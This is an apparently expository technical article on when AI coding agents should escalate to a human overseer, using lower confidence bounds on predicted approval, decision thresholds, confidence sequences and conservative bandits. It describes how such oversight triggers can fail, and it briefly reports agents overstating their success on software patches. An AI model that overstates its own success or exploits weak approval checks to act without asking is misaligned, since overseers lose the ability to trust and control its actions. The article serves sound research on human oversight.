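# Pessimistic Confidence Bounds on Overseer Approval as a Rule for When AI Agents Escalate

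## What it means to act only on near-certain approval

A pessimistic confidence bound on overseer approval is a low estimate of how likely a person is to approve an action that an AI agent is considering. The agent predicts the likelihood of approval, then works out how low it could plausibly be, given how much it has seen of the person's decisions. It acts alone only if this lower figure is high enough, and otherwise asks the person first. Such a rule is needed because of the number of actions agents take. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that humans cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability.

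A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Most of the commands are harmless, like running the project's tests, but a few delete directories, install code from the internet, or overwrite the team's shared copy of the project. In this example, the developer is the *overseer*, the person whose approval the agent predicts. When the agent is unsure, it *escalates*, meaning it pauses and asks the overseer to decide. The agent's *approval model* is its learned estimate of the probability that the overseer would approve a given command.

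From that model and the record behind it, the agent computes a *lower confidence bound*, L. This number lies below the true probability of approval with probability at least 1 − δ, if the assumptions behind the calculation hold. The designer chooses the *failure probability* δ, often 5%. The rule is then:

run the command if L ≥ τ; otherwise escalate.

The *threshold* τ is the lowest bound at which the agent may act without asking. A *trigger* is any rule that decides case by case whether the agent acts or escalates, and this rule is one of several triggers.

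Coding products currently use other methods to decide when to ask the user. Anthropic's Claude Code has a manual mode, which stops before most file edits, shell commands and network requests, and an auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. According to *Choose a permission mode* in the Claude Code Docs, auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions, though the software never approves recognised deletions of critical paths by itself unless the user has switched that protection off. OpenAI's Codex also has a reviewing model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a walled-off part of the machine and needed no review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720, and only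 three of the seven refusals ended with a question to the user. These reviewers' verdicts are a yes or a no, whereas a lower bound on approval also reflects how much evidence supports a yes.

### Approval-directed agents

The idea of steering an agent by predicted approval goes back to 2014, when the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described "approval-directed" agents. Such an agent estimates how its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasted this with a goal-directed agent, which picks the action that best brings about some outcome. He thought approval-directed agents would fail more gracefully, because an overseer who rated actions carelessly would probably produce a half-hearted agent rather than a hostile one.

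An agent that takes the action with the highest expected rating will always act, even when that rating is poor or based on almost no evidence. Christiano came close to a remedy when discussing his own programming. He had written a function that used a simple heuristic to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation. He could instead have labelled some examples with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice. He noted that the model could then decide when to use each method and when to ask him for more training data. Asking him is escalation, though he set no level of confidence for it. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* states the wider aim of building systems that are aware of their own limitations and behave conservatively in light of them.

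### Where the threshold comes from

Christiano also describes a case where a high chance of approval is not enough. An agent must decide whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, the agent drives across, because crossing is most likely to earn the 1 and the ratings don't reflect how bad a collapse would be.

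Costs bring it back in. Suppose for now that the agent knows p, the probability that the overseer would approve. Asking costs Q, the price of interrupting the developer, whatever the answer. Acting costs nothing if the developer would have approved and E if not, so on average it costs (1 − p) × E. Acting is at least as cheap as asking when

(1 − p) × E ≤ Q, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − Q/E.

The agent acts without asking only if the probability of approval is at least τ = 1 − (loss from asking ÷ loss from a wrong action). If a wrong action is ten times as bad as asking, τ is 0.9. If it is a hundred times as bad, τ is 0.99. If it is only twice as bad, τ is 0.5, so the agent would act on an even chance of approval.

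DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost for an agent that estimates how likely it is to have predicted a person's preference correctly. Their proof assumes perfect calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and they list their assumption that costs are known and fixed as a limitation. The reasoning predates AI agents, and *The threshold model revisited* recounts how Pauker and Kassirer set the threshold for treating a patient at the probability of disease where a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating.

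A coding agent's errors range from an unwanted reformatting of a file, which a developer can undo in seconds, to the deletion of the only copy of a dataset, which is permanent. Using the same τ for every command therefore makes little sense. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses this with separate tests, so that its agent escalates if the estimated probability of success falls below a threshold, if the action belongs to a set of irreversible actions, or if it costs more than the agent's spending limit. The estimated probability is a single number that doesn't reflect how little data it may be based on.

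### Two reasons for a low bound

In practice the agent never knows p. It has only a record of past decisions, and different records can produce the same bound. Here are four that a developer might leave for one class of command, such as installing packages.

| Past requests approved | Mean estimate of approval | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.917 | 0.741 |
| 29 of 29 | 0.968 | 0.902 |
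| 760 of 1,000 | 0.759 | 0.737 |
| 920 of 1,000 | 0.919 | 0.904 |

The middle column is the posterior mean, the average of all possible approval rates weighted by how plausible each is given the record. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any data come in. The last column is an exact binomial bound, which uses no prior.

The first row comes from *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), where Taneja and Weber use it to argue against a common rule of thumb that lets an agent stop asking after ten clean approvals. They point out that the estimated chance of failure on the eleventh try is then only about 8.3%, but ten clean approvals cannot exclude a true failure rate as high as 25.9%.

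After ten approvals out of ten, the bound is low because the agent has seen so few decisions. Nineteen more approvals without a refusal would lift it past 0.9. After 760 approvals out of 1,000, the bound is just as low, this time because the developer refuses about a quarter of these requests. Another thousand decisions with the same approval rate would barely change it.

When an overseer is divided, it helps to find out what separates the refusals from the approvals. Perhaps the developer allows new packages in a scratch environment but refuses them in the product that customers use. Splitting the class in two would then give two clear answers. If the overseer is a team whose members disagree, they need to agree on a policy, which the agent cannot do for them. If the answer depends on something the agent cannot see, the agent is right to ask every time.

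Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, while aleatoric uncertainty is variation that more data of the same kind can't remove. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) draws a related distinction between deferral, where the agent hands the decision to someone else, and clarification, where it keeps the decision but seeks information that can resolve aleatoric uncertainty. For example, an agent may do better to clarify by asking "Does this project accept new dependencies?" than to defer by asking "May I run this?"

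Disagreement among overseers is not rare. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers of 125 agent actions had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If any of those reviewers might be on duty, some actions will never have a probability of approval near 1, whatever the agent learns.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a separate record for each class of action and warns against giving an agent authority based on a percentage from a handful of cases. It also warns that approval rates can hide corrections. If a developer corrects every proposal before accepting it, the approval rate is 100%, but an agent that took this as permission to act alone would repeat the errors the developer had been correcting.

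### Mean or lower bound

The rule compares a bound on an unknown probability with a threshold derived for a known one. For a single decision, this looks like a mistake. Suppose the agent is unsure of p but has a posterior distribution that correctly weighs what it knows. The expected loss from acting is then the average of (1 − p) × E over that distribution. Because the loss is linear in p, its average depends only on the mean of p, not on the spread. The agent should therefore make the same decision for any two records with the same mean.

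In the table, ten approvals out of ten and 920 out of 1,000 give almost the same mean, about 0.92. At a threshold of 0.9, an agent that uses the mean runs the command in both cases, while an agent that uses the bound escalates in the first. In that case, the expected loss from acting is equivalent to 0.83 questions, so escalating is worse by about a sixth of a question. If every request is approved, the mean reaches 0.9 after eight approvals and the bound after 29.

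Medical statisticians have argued at length against requiring near-certainty before acting. *Decision curve analysis*, an article on judging prediction models by their practical benefit, argues that demanding statistical significance before adopting a model would often require samples in the millions and delay treatment strategies that are probably better. In its example, a statistician choosing between two bus routes on inconclusive data should take the bus that looks better and perhaps collect more bus times for the next trip. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of which tasks people hand to AI, shows the same drawback. A user who requires an upper confidence bound on the AI's error to be below a cut-off delegates less than a user who knows the error on each task and delegates whenever it is below that cut-off.

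The objection does not justify trusting whatever probability a model outputs. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* recommends averaging over the whole uncertainty distribution instead of using a single fitted equation that ignores uncertainty in the parameters. Suppose the coding agent gives 80% weight to a model on which approval has probability 0.99, and 20% to one on which it has probability 0.5. The first model alone would clear a threshold of 0.9, but the average is 0.892, so the agent should ask. A properly computed mean therefore already includes some of the caution that people want from a bound.

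A defender of the bound can reply that the objection's weakest premise is that the posterior is sound. After ten clean approvals, a uniform prior gives a mean of 0.917, and the agent acts. A slightly more sceptical prior, equivalent to having already seen one extra approval and one extra refusal, gives 0.857, and the agent asks. The decision therefore depends on an unchecked assumption, whereas the binomial bound is 0.741 in both cases. After a thousand cases, the two priors give nearly the same mean, and the bound loses this advantage.

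A lower bound also helps little if the estimates behind it are inaccurate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex judged finished software patches and predicted a 73% success rate, when the true rate was 35%. A bound set a few points below 73% would still be far too high. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) provides some evidence from simulated finance on when blanket caution helps. A policy that pulled decisions back toward a validated reference process did best when the AI was persistently poor, and a policy that adapted step by step did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. Neither policy used a lower bound, so the comparison is loose.

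The formula already accounts for much of the harm from irreversible errors. A catastrophic error has a very large E, which pushes τ toward 1, and that higher threshold can be applied to the mean as well as to the bound. Irreversibility also gives the agent a reason to wait. Health economists face a similar choice when deciding whether to adopt a new treatment while a trial is still running. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* explains that if the decision is reversible, an agency can approve the treatment and keep collecting data. Large costs that it could never recover may favour withholding approval until the data are in. For the coding agent, this justifies asking before an irreversible deletion, even when the mean favours deleting, if the answer or anything the agent learns while waiting could change the decision.

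Another version of the reply does not rely on expected cost. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) argues that authorization cannot be only a soft penalty that a large enough benefit outweighs, and that an agent should not execute an external action while authorization is unknown. An overseer might likewise require 95% confidence that they would refuse the agent at most one time in ten. A lower bound on the approval rate is a natural way to test this constraint. The argument works only for overseers who want such a constraint and accept the agent's extra questions.

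The strongest case for the bound is that one answer can guide many later decisions. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 92% chance that the developer allows all package installs and an 8% chance that the developer allows none. Fifty installs lie ahead, and each unwanted one does as much harm as interrupting the developer with ten questions. If the agent considers only the next install, it should act, because the expected harm is equivalent to 0.8 questions and asking takes one. But if nobody notices the mistakes, acting all fifty times has an expected harm equivalent to 40 questions, when a single question would have settled whether installs are allowed. If the developer would instead notice the first unwanted install and complain, acting would give the agent the same information at an expected harm of 0.8 questions, and asking first would no longer be better. Now suppose that the developer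 approves 92% of installs for reasons that change from day to day. Today's answer then doesn't help predict tomorrow's, and the agent should base its decision on the mean probability of approval.

A lower bound gets both cases roughly right. It is far below the mean when the record is thin, which is when the agent learns the most from an answer, and close to the mean when the record is long. An agent that escalates is acting and gathering data at once, whereas the bus-route argument treats the two separately. Still, the bound is a crude substitute for calculating how useful an answer would be. It ignores how many similar decisions lie ahead, so the agent would escalate the last install of a project as readily as the first.

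In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that considers each task separately and asks a question only when the expected improvement in its final choice outweighs the burden of asking. The agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. In one setting of the guessing game, it scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold. These results are good evidence for weighing the stakes rather than using a single fixed cut-off. They don't settle the dispute over the pessimistic bound, because none of the alternatives used one and the method doesn't count what the agent could learn from an answer about later tasks.

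### A rule assembled from parts

No published work appears to test the complete rule, with a lower bound on the predicted approval of an individual action as the trigger. Its parts come from separate literatures. Approval-directed agents supply the quantity to predict and decision theory supplies the threshold. For the guarantee there are four candidates:

- conservative bandits, which try new options while keeping losses against a known baseline within a budget;
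- safe reinforcement learning, which keeps an agent within limits with high probability;
- selective prediction, in which a model answers only some cases and controls its error rate on those;
- conformal abstention, which sets a cut-off for declining to answer from a sample of past cases.

The system that Taneja and Weber describe comes closest to this rule. It sorts an agent's commands into 33 classes and lets commands in a class run unattended after enough consecutive clean human approvals. At a tolerated failure rate of 5%, the exact binomial bound requires 59 in a row. A refusal resets the count, so an agent whose true failure rate is exactly 5% would need 392 approvals on average to qualify. Thirteen severe classes, including destructive commands and access to credentials, can never run unattended. The system bounds approval for each class as a whole and does not predict whether a particular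 command would be approved. Taneja and Weber derived the thresholds mathematically and did not test whether they lead to better decisions.

Other work predicts individual approvals, but without a confidence bound. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected permission decisions from 205 people and trained a model to predict them. It was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% on its high-confidence predictions, where confidence is the model's own score. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Microsoft's Agent Framework already lets an agent escalate when its confidence drops below a threshold. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, give a statistical guarantee based on expert judgments, but it applies to a whole policy for releasing answers,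 not to any single answer.

A direct test would compare the bound with the mean on the same stream of commands, with the same overseer and costs. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines two measures that would suit this test: the share of unauthorised actions that the agent executes without escalating, and the share of escalations in which human review changes the outcome or confirms that the action needed approval.

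## Estimating approval and computing its lower bound

The simplest approval model is a tally of past answers. For each class of commands, the agent estimates the probability of approval as the share of past requests that the developer approved, and computes the lower bound from the same counts.

### Counting approvals

The usual tool is the exact binomial bound, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934. Suppose the developer has approved k of n requests. For any candidate rate p, the binomial distribution gives the probability of seeing k or more approvals. The lower p is, the less likely such a record becomes. The bound L is the rate at which that probability has fallen to δ:

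Σ (from i = k to n) of C(n, i) × Lⁱ × (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i requests out of n.

If the developer has approved everything, the sum has a single term, Lⁿ = δ, so L is the nth root of δ. At δ = 0.05, five approvals out of five give a bound of 0.55. The same formula gives the run of 29 approvals needed to clear 0.9, because 0.9²⁹ is 0.047, just below δ, while 0.9²⁸ is 0.052. One refusal raises the total number of requests needed from 29 to 46, and a second raises it to 61. If the developer has approved 48 of 50 requests, or 96%, the bound is 0.88, and the developer would have to approve the next 11 as well to lift it past 0.9.

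Statistical software usually reports a two-sided 95% interval, which splits the 5% error probability between its two ends. Its lower end is a one-sided 97.5% bound, and the agent would need 36 approvals with no rejections to bring it above 0.9.

"Exact" means that the bound holds with at least 95% probability whatever the true approval rate is. The probability is often noticeably higher, so many statisticians consider the bound too conservative. Thulin (2013) finds in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that a two-sided exact interval is on average longer than the best approximate ones by about 1/n, or 0.02 after 50 requests. The exact bound also differs little from a Bayesian one. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian bound after k approvals in n requests equals the exact bound after k + 1 in n + 1, so it exceeds 0.9 after 28 straight approvals instead of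 29.

The choice of formula matters less than its assumptions that every request in the class has the same chance of approval and that the answers are independent. A developer who clicks "yes" to ten prompts in a minute has probably made closer to one decision than ten, in which case the answers are not independent.

Many proofs in machine learning use a cruder bound, Hoeffding's:

L = k/n − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

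Hoeffding's bound works for any quantity between 0 and 1, so it would also suit an overseer who gives graded ratings. But its margin depends only on n, so it has to be wide enough for the largest possible variance. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The bound is therefore weakest for an agent that acts only on near-certain approval. For 48 approvals out of 50, it gives 0.79. If every answer is an approval, it needs 150 answers to exceed 0.9 and 14,979 to exceed 0.99, while the exact bound needs only 299 to exceed 0.99. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) also criticizes bounds of this type for not adapting to the true variance, and develops alternatives that do.

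### Checking the bound after every answer

The 5% failure probability applies to a bound computed once, on a record whose length doesn't depend on the answers. A coding agent would more naturally recompute the bound after every answer and stop asking as soon as the bound clears the threshold.

Suppose the developer's true approval rate is exactly 0.9, so that any lower bound above 0.9 is wrong. The agent can first make this mistake after 29 answers, and the probability that it does is 4.7%. If the developer has refused one request, the agent can make the mistake after 46 answers, and if the developer has refused two, after 61. By then the probability of a mistake has reached 9.0%, and with unlimited answers it would reach 100%. Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, describe a related failure in which someone who keeps recomputing ordinary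 confidence intervals for the mean of a normal distribution as data accumulate will, with probability 1, eventually get two that do not overlap. The agent's mistake is also hard to undo, because once the agent stops asking, it stops collecting the answers that would reveal the error.

If an agent makes 1,000 decisions and each bound has a 5% chance (δ) of being wrong, it should expect up to 50 wrong bounds. If the failures were independent, the chance of having none would be about 5 in 10²³. A crude remedy is to divide δ by 1,000, which keeps the chance of any failure below 5%. Each bound then has at most a 0.005% chance of being wrong, and a class of commands needs 94 approvals with no rejections for its lower bound to exceed 0.9.

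A *confidence sequence* is more efficient. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals, one after each observation, that all contain the true value with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the δ used here. They show that this is equivalent to being valid whenever the user chooses to stop. An agent needs this property if it decides for itself when to stop asking.

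The statistician Herbert Robbins gave a simple recipe in 1970, which Pace and Salvan revive. Compute the likelihood of the whole record under each candidate rate p, average these likelihoods over all rates using weights fixed in advance, and keep every p whose likelihood is at least δ times the average. After n clean approvals, the likelihood of p is pⁿ. With equal weights, the average is 1/(n + 1), so the bound is

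L = (δ / (n + 1))^(1/n).

This bound first exceeds 0.9 after 69 consecutive approvals. That is more than the 29 needed for a single decision but fewer than the 94 needed when the agent divides δ by 1,000, and the guarantee still holds after the thousandth decision.

| Requests approved | Exact bound, one decision | Hoeffding's bound, one decision | Robbins' bound, all times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
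| 29 of 29 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 48 of 50 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 150 of 150 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

From 29 approvals on, Robbins' bound is higher than Hoeffding's, even though its guarantee is much stronger, because it uses the fact that the answers are yes or no. Howard and colleagues report that an interval valid at all times is less than twice as wide as the usual one, over record lengths spanning five orders of magnitude.

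Robbins' guarantee covers one class of commands. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, extend a bound of this kind to K actions by dividing δ by K. If the agent did the same for 20 classes, each would need 101 clean approvals, or 2,020 questions in all, which few developers would tolerate. If a wrong command wastes a few seconds, the one-decision bound is probably good enough, since the long-run rate of mistakes is what matters. The case for the stricter bound is much stronger if a single wrong clearance could permanently destroy data.

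### Commands that never repeat exactly

Counting works if the classes are broad enough for each to collect enough commands. But two installs in the same class can differ in the package, its source and the project that receives it. Narrower classes would separate them, but each new class would start with no record. The alternative is to describe each command by a list of features, such as whether it uses the network or whether the developer can undo it, and let the agent learn from commands that are similar but not identical.

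In a linear model, the probability of approval is a weighted sum of the features. Write x for the features of the new command and θ̂ for the weights that the agent has estimated from past answers. The bound that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove then gives

L(x) = x·θ̂ − β √(xᵀV⁻¹x).

The matrix V adds up the features of all past commands, plus a small constant λ that keeps the calculation stable. The square root is small if the agent has seen many commands with features like those of x, and large if x combines features in a way that past commands don't cover. The multiplier is

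β = R √(2 ln(√(det V / det λI) / δ)) + √λ S,

where I is the identity matrix, R measures the noise in the answers (½ is enough for yes or no) and S is an assumed limit on the size of the true weights.

In the simplest case, one feature marks local commands and another marks network commands. The developer has approved 100 local commands and four network commands, and refused none. With λ = 1 and S = √2, β is about 3.16. The square root is 0.10 for a local command and 0.45 for a network command. The lower bound is 0.68 for local commands and below zero for network commands, which is uninformative. The exact binomial bound for 100 approvals out of 100 is 0.97, so the linear bound is much looser than one the agent could get by counting. The linear bound is useful when features overlap. An agent that has seen many network commands and many commands outside the project folder can compute a fairly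 tight bound for a command that is both, even if it has never seen one.

The linear bound also holds at all times, and it stays valid even when the choice of each command depends on everything that came before. A coding agent needs this second property because it collects answers only on the commands it escalates. The bound's weakness is its assumption that approval follows a weighted sum. If that assumption is false, more data will narrow the bound around the wrong value.

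A Gaussian process relaxes the formula. The designer chooses a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two commands are, and the model predicts approval for a new command from the answers to similar ones. It produces a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which grows as x moves away from anything in the record. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a lower bound of the form μ(x) − βσ(x), with

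β = B + R √(2(ln(e/δ) + γ)),

where γ is the most that n observations could reveal about the unknown function. The bound holds for every x and after every observation at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

This guarantee depends on B, an assumed limit on how complicated the true function is when measured by the chosen kernel. Roughly, B restricts how sharply approval can change between commands that the kernel treats as similar. That assumption is worrying for shell commands, because a command that deletes a temporary build folder may differ by a few characters from one that deletes the whole project, and a kernel that compares text would treat them as similar. A kernel based on what the commands do would be safer, but somebody has to design it, and B can't be determined from the record of approvals alone.

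### Scores that are not bounds

Large neural networks have no practical formula of this kind. A common substitute is an ensemble. The designer trains several approval models on the same record, varying the random starting point or resampling the data, and subtracts some multiple of their disagreement from their average prediction. Disagreement is often a useful warning that a command is unfamiliar, but it is a heuristic and doesn't provide a failure probability δ.

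Suppose the record contains ten approvals and no refusals. Every resample then consists entirely of approvals, so if each model predicts the share of approvals in its resample, they all predict 1 and their disagreement is zero. A trigger that subtracts disagreement from the mean would use a lower bound of 1, whereas the exact lower bound is 0.74. More complicated models have the same problem in a less obvious form, because they learn from the same answers and can all be wrong in the same direction.

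Some systems replace the ensemble with the confidence score that a language model gives its own prediction. The permission study by Wu and colleagues is a good test of how useful such a score can be. Participants imagined training a futuristic personal assistant, and each answered 20 questions about whether it could share a piece of their data with a tool, in settings from entertainment to finance. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant requested data it didn't need. Participants could answer "always share" or "never share", or they could say yes or no just once and ask to be asked again.

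The predictor combined OpenAI's o3-mini, which read a description of the person and their earlier decisions, with a second model that added recommendations based on people with similar histories. Wu and colleagues tested it on 7,563 decisions from 181 of the participants, using questions held out of training. About 69% of these decisions were approvals, so always predicting "yes" would have been 69% accurate. The predictor was 85.1% accurate. Without any history of the person's decisions, its accuracy fell to 66.9%, worse than always predicting "yes". Answers to between one and four earlier queries raised this to 77.7%.

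The 94.4% accuracy applies only to the 25.9% of predictions that scored at least 0.91. An agent using this cut-off would refer the other three quarters of its decisions to the user. The researchers seem to have picked the cut-off using the same predictions on which they measured its accuracy, so the 94.4% may be slightly too high. Without the cut-off, accuracy also varied widely between users, averaging 97.6% for the fifth predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth predicted worst.

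A bigger limitation for escalation is that the test left out every answer that included "ask me next time". When the data was needed for the task, participants gave such answers more than half the time. Someone who says "yes, but ask me next time" has approved the action but refused to let the agent take it alone in future. An escalation trigger has to predict that second decision too, and the reported accuracy doesn't measure how well it can be predicted.

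### The limit on assumption-free bounds

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves that a bound for each command cannot become precise if it makes no assumptions about classes, linear formulas or kernels. The result applies when features vary continuously, so that no command ever recurs exactly. An interval for the probability of approval that is valid for every possible pattern of approvals then cannot shrink to zero length, however long the record is, unless each command is certain to be approved or certain to be rejected. This is true even if the interval only has to be right for 95% of new commands on average. If the developer approves every command with probability 0.9, the average length of a 95% interval is at least 0.75.

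An example with two imaginary developers shows why. One approves every command with probability 0.95. The other always approves half of all commands and approves the rest with probability just under 0.9, and a command's features don't indicate which half it belongs to. If no command recurs, the two developers' records look the same.

For the second developer, a bound of 0.9 is wrong for half of all commands. A valid bound may be wrong for only 5% of all commands, so it can reach 0.9 for at most a tenth of that half. Because the agent can't tell the halves apart, the bound can reach 0.9 for at most a tenth of all commands. The agent can't tell the developers apart either, so the same limit applies to the first developer, who approves any given command 95% of the time.

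In general, it follows from a lemma in Barber's paper that if every command has the same probability p of approval, the *action rate*, the share of cases in which the agent acts without asking, can be at most

δ(1 − τ) / (1 − p).

With δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.9, this is 10% when p is 0.95 and 50% when p is 0.99. Collecting more approvals would not raise it.

Commands are text, and developers run many of them repeatedly. In *Distribution-free inference for regression*, Lee and Barber (2021) find that an assumption-free interval can shrink only if the number of distinct cases that commonly occur is well below the square of the number of records. For 1,000 recorded decisions, the threshold is around a million distinct commands. If there were 10,000, all equally common, the agent would never have seen about 90% of new commands. But the record would also contain about 50 matching pairs, and such repeats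 make it possible to estimate how far a fitted approval model is from the truth. The agent could make more of its commands count as repeats by ignoring irrelevant details such as temporary file names. The guarantee is still an average over commands, so the errors could be concentrated among the rare ones.

A trigger's guarantee therefore either depends on some assumed structure or holds only on average. An average guarantee is easy to get. Suppose the agent groups the commands that its approval model scores highest, and the developer approves 580 of 600 commands in that group. As long as new commands come from the same source as those 600, the exact lower bound on the group's approval rate is 0.95, however bad the model is. Some commands in the group might still have only an even chance of approval.

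Conservative bandits and safe reinforcement learning mostly assume structure. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) assume a linear model and compute a set of weights that, with high probability, contains the true ones at all times. Their algorithm tries a new action only if, under the worst weights in that set, its total reward including that action would stay above a fixed fraction of a known baseline policy's total. Otherwise it follows the baseline. In safe reinforcement learning, an agent can use Gaussian-process bounds to build a "safe set" of actions and choose only from that set.

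Selective prediction and conformal abstention give guarantees that hold only on average. Selective prediction controls the *selective risk*, the error rate among only those cases in which the agent acted. Conformal abstention relies on *exchangeability*, the assumption that past and new cases could be reordered without changing their joint probability, and doesn't need a correct model of approval. Both can work with a neural network that nobody understands, whereas methods that assume structure generally can't. But a low average error rate can hide consistent failure on one kind of case. If deletions make up 1% of the commands an agent runs, it could be wrong about every one of them and still have an error rate below 5%.

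## Conservative bandits: a budget for unproven actions

An agent that compares L with τ judges each command separately, so a long run of good decisions doesn't let it try a command it knows little about. A conservative bandit instead keeps a running total of how well it has done, and may try an unproven action whenever that total would stay high enough even after a bad result.

In a *multi-armed bandit*, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions, or "arms", and sees only that arm's reward. Each arm has an unknown mean reward between 0 and 1. The agent's *regret* is the reward it gives up by not choosing the best arm every time. To keep regret low, the agent has to try unfamiliar arms, and ordinary bandit algorithms do most of this at the start, when they have the least data.

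Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The existing website is the default arm, with mean reward μ₀. After every round t, the agent's choices must satisfy

μ(I₁) + μ(I₂) + … + μ(Iₜ) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t,

where μ(Iₛ) is the mean reward of the arm that the agent chose in round s, and α is the fraction of the default's reward that it may give up (0.1 for the company). The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the *budget*. Each play of the default adds αμ₀ to it, and any arm with a mean below (1 − α)μ₀ reduces it.

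### What a question is worth

For the coding agent, the default arm is escalation, and the other arms are classes of commands that it could run without asking. The constraint requires every arm to have a reward. Say a command earns 1 if the developer would have approved it and 0 if not, so the mean reward of a class is its probability of approval. Asking must then earn something between 0 and 1. If it earned 0, any behaviour would satisfy the constraint, and if it earned 1, no command could do better than asking.

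The costs from the first section settle the value. A wrong action costs E, which is the whole distance from 1 to 0 on this scale, and a question costs Q. Asking therefore earns

μ₀ = 1 − Q/E,

which is the threshold τ. If a wrong action is ten times as bad as a question, μ₀ is 0.9.

This scale makes α more permissive than it looks. With μ₀ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the agent must earn at least 0.81 per command on average. Always asking loses 0.1 per command, and the constraint lets the agent lose 0.19, almost twice as much. If a wrong action is a hundred times as bad as a question, always asking loses only 0.01, and the same α lets the agent lose 0.109, almost eleven times as much. The designer would have to lower α to 0.01 to keep the loss to about double in that case. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead limits the extra loss directly, letting the agent's expected total loss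 exceed the baseline's only by an amount that grows logarithmically.

### Conservative UCB

The algorithm of Wu and colleagues, Conservative UCB, goes through four steps in each round.

1. For each of the K arms other than the default, compute an interval around its average reward so far. After s plays, the interval extends √(2 ln(Ks³/δ) / s) on either side. Its lower end never goes below 0, and it is 0 for an arm that the agent has never played.
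2. Find the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. "UCB" stands for this upper confidence bound. An arm can come top because it has done well or because the agent knows little about it.
3. Compute a lower bound on the budget as it would stand after playing that arm. To do this, add up the lower ends for every past play and for the new one, counting each play of the default as μ₀, and subtract (1 − α)μ₀t.
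4. If the result is at least 0, play the arm. Otherwise play the default.

The agent thus chooses which arm to try optimistically, but checks pessimistically whether the budget allows it. It recomputes the lower ends of the intervals in every round, so good results from an arm also raise the credit for earlier plays of that arm. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals are correct in every round, and the constraint then always holds.

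With the same probability, the regret after n rounds is at most of the order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L here stands for a term that grows only logarithmically with n, not for the lower bound on approval. The square root is the regret of ordinary UCB, which has no constraint. The constraint adds the other term. Wu and colleagues compare this with a simpler approach that plays the default until it has saved enough to cover the worst that ordinary UCB could do. Its regret is of the order of ordinary UCB's multiplied by 1/(αμ₀), which is about 11 when μ₀ = 0.9 and α = 0.1.

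The constraint adds to the regret instead of multiplying it because each arm can drain only a limited amount from the budget's lower bound. As the agent plays an arm, it either finds that the arm is poor and stops choosing it, or finds that the arm earns enough to stop draining the budget. Each play of the default restores αμ₀, so the total drain divided by αμ₀ limits how often the agent has to fall back on the default. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. For any algorithm that meets the constraint whatever the arms' means are, some set of means makes the regret at least of order K/(αμ₀) or √(Kn), whichever is larger. This holds even if the constraint applies only to the final total.

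"Conservative Bandits" tests its algorithm, Conservative UCB, on simulated arms. The default arm had a mean of 0.5, the best arm 0.6 and the other three 0.4. With α = 0.1, the agent has to average 0.45, so one play of a poor arm uses up 0.05 of the budget and one play of the default restores it. Over long runs, the average regret of Conservative UCB came close to that of ordinary UCB. A competing algorithm that applies the constraint only to the final total had low regret but broke the constraint in the early rounds. No arm in this simulation was much worse than the default, so the results are little evidence of how the algorithm would handle actions as harmful as a mistaken deletion.

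### Nine questions for one gamble

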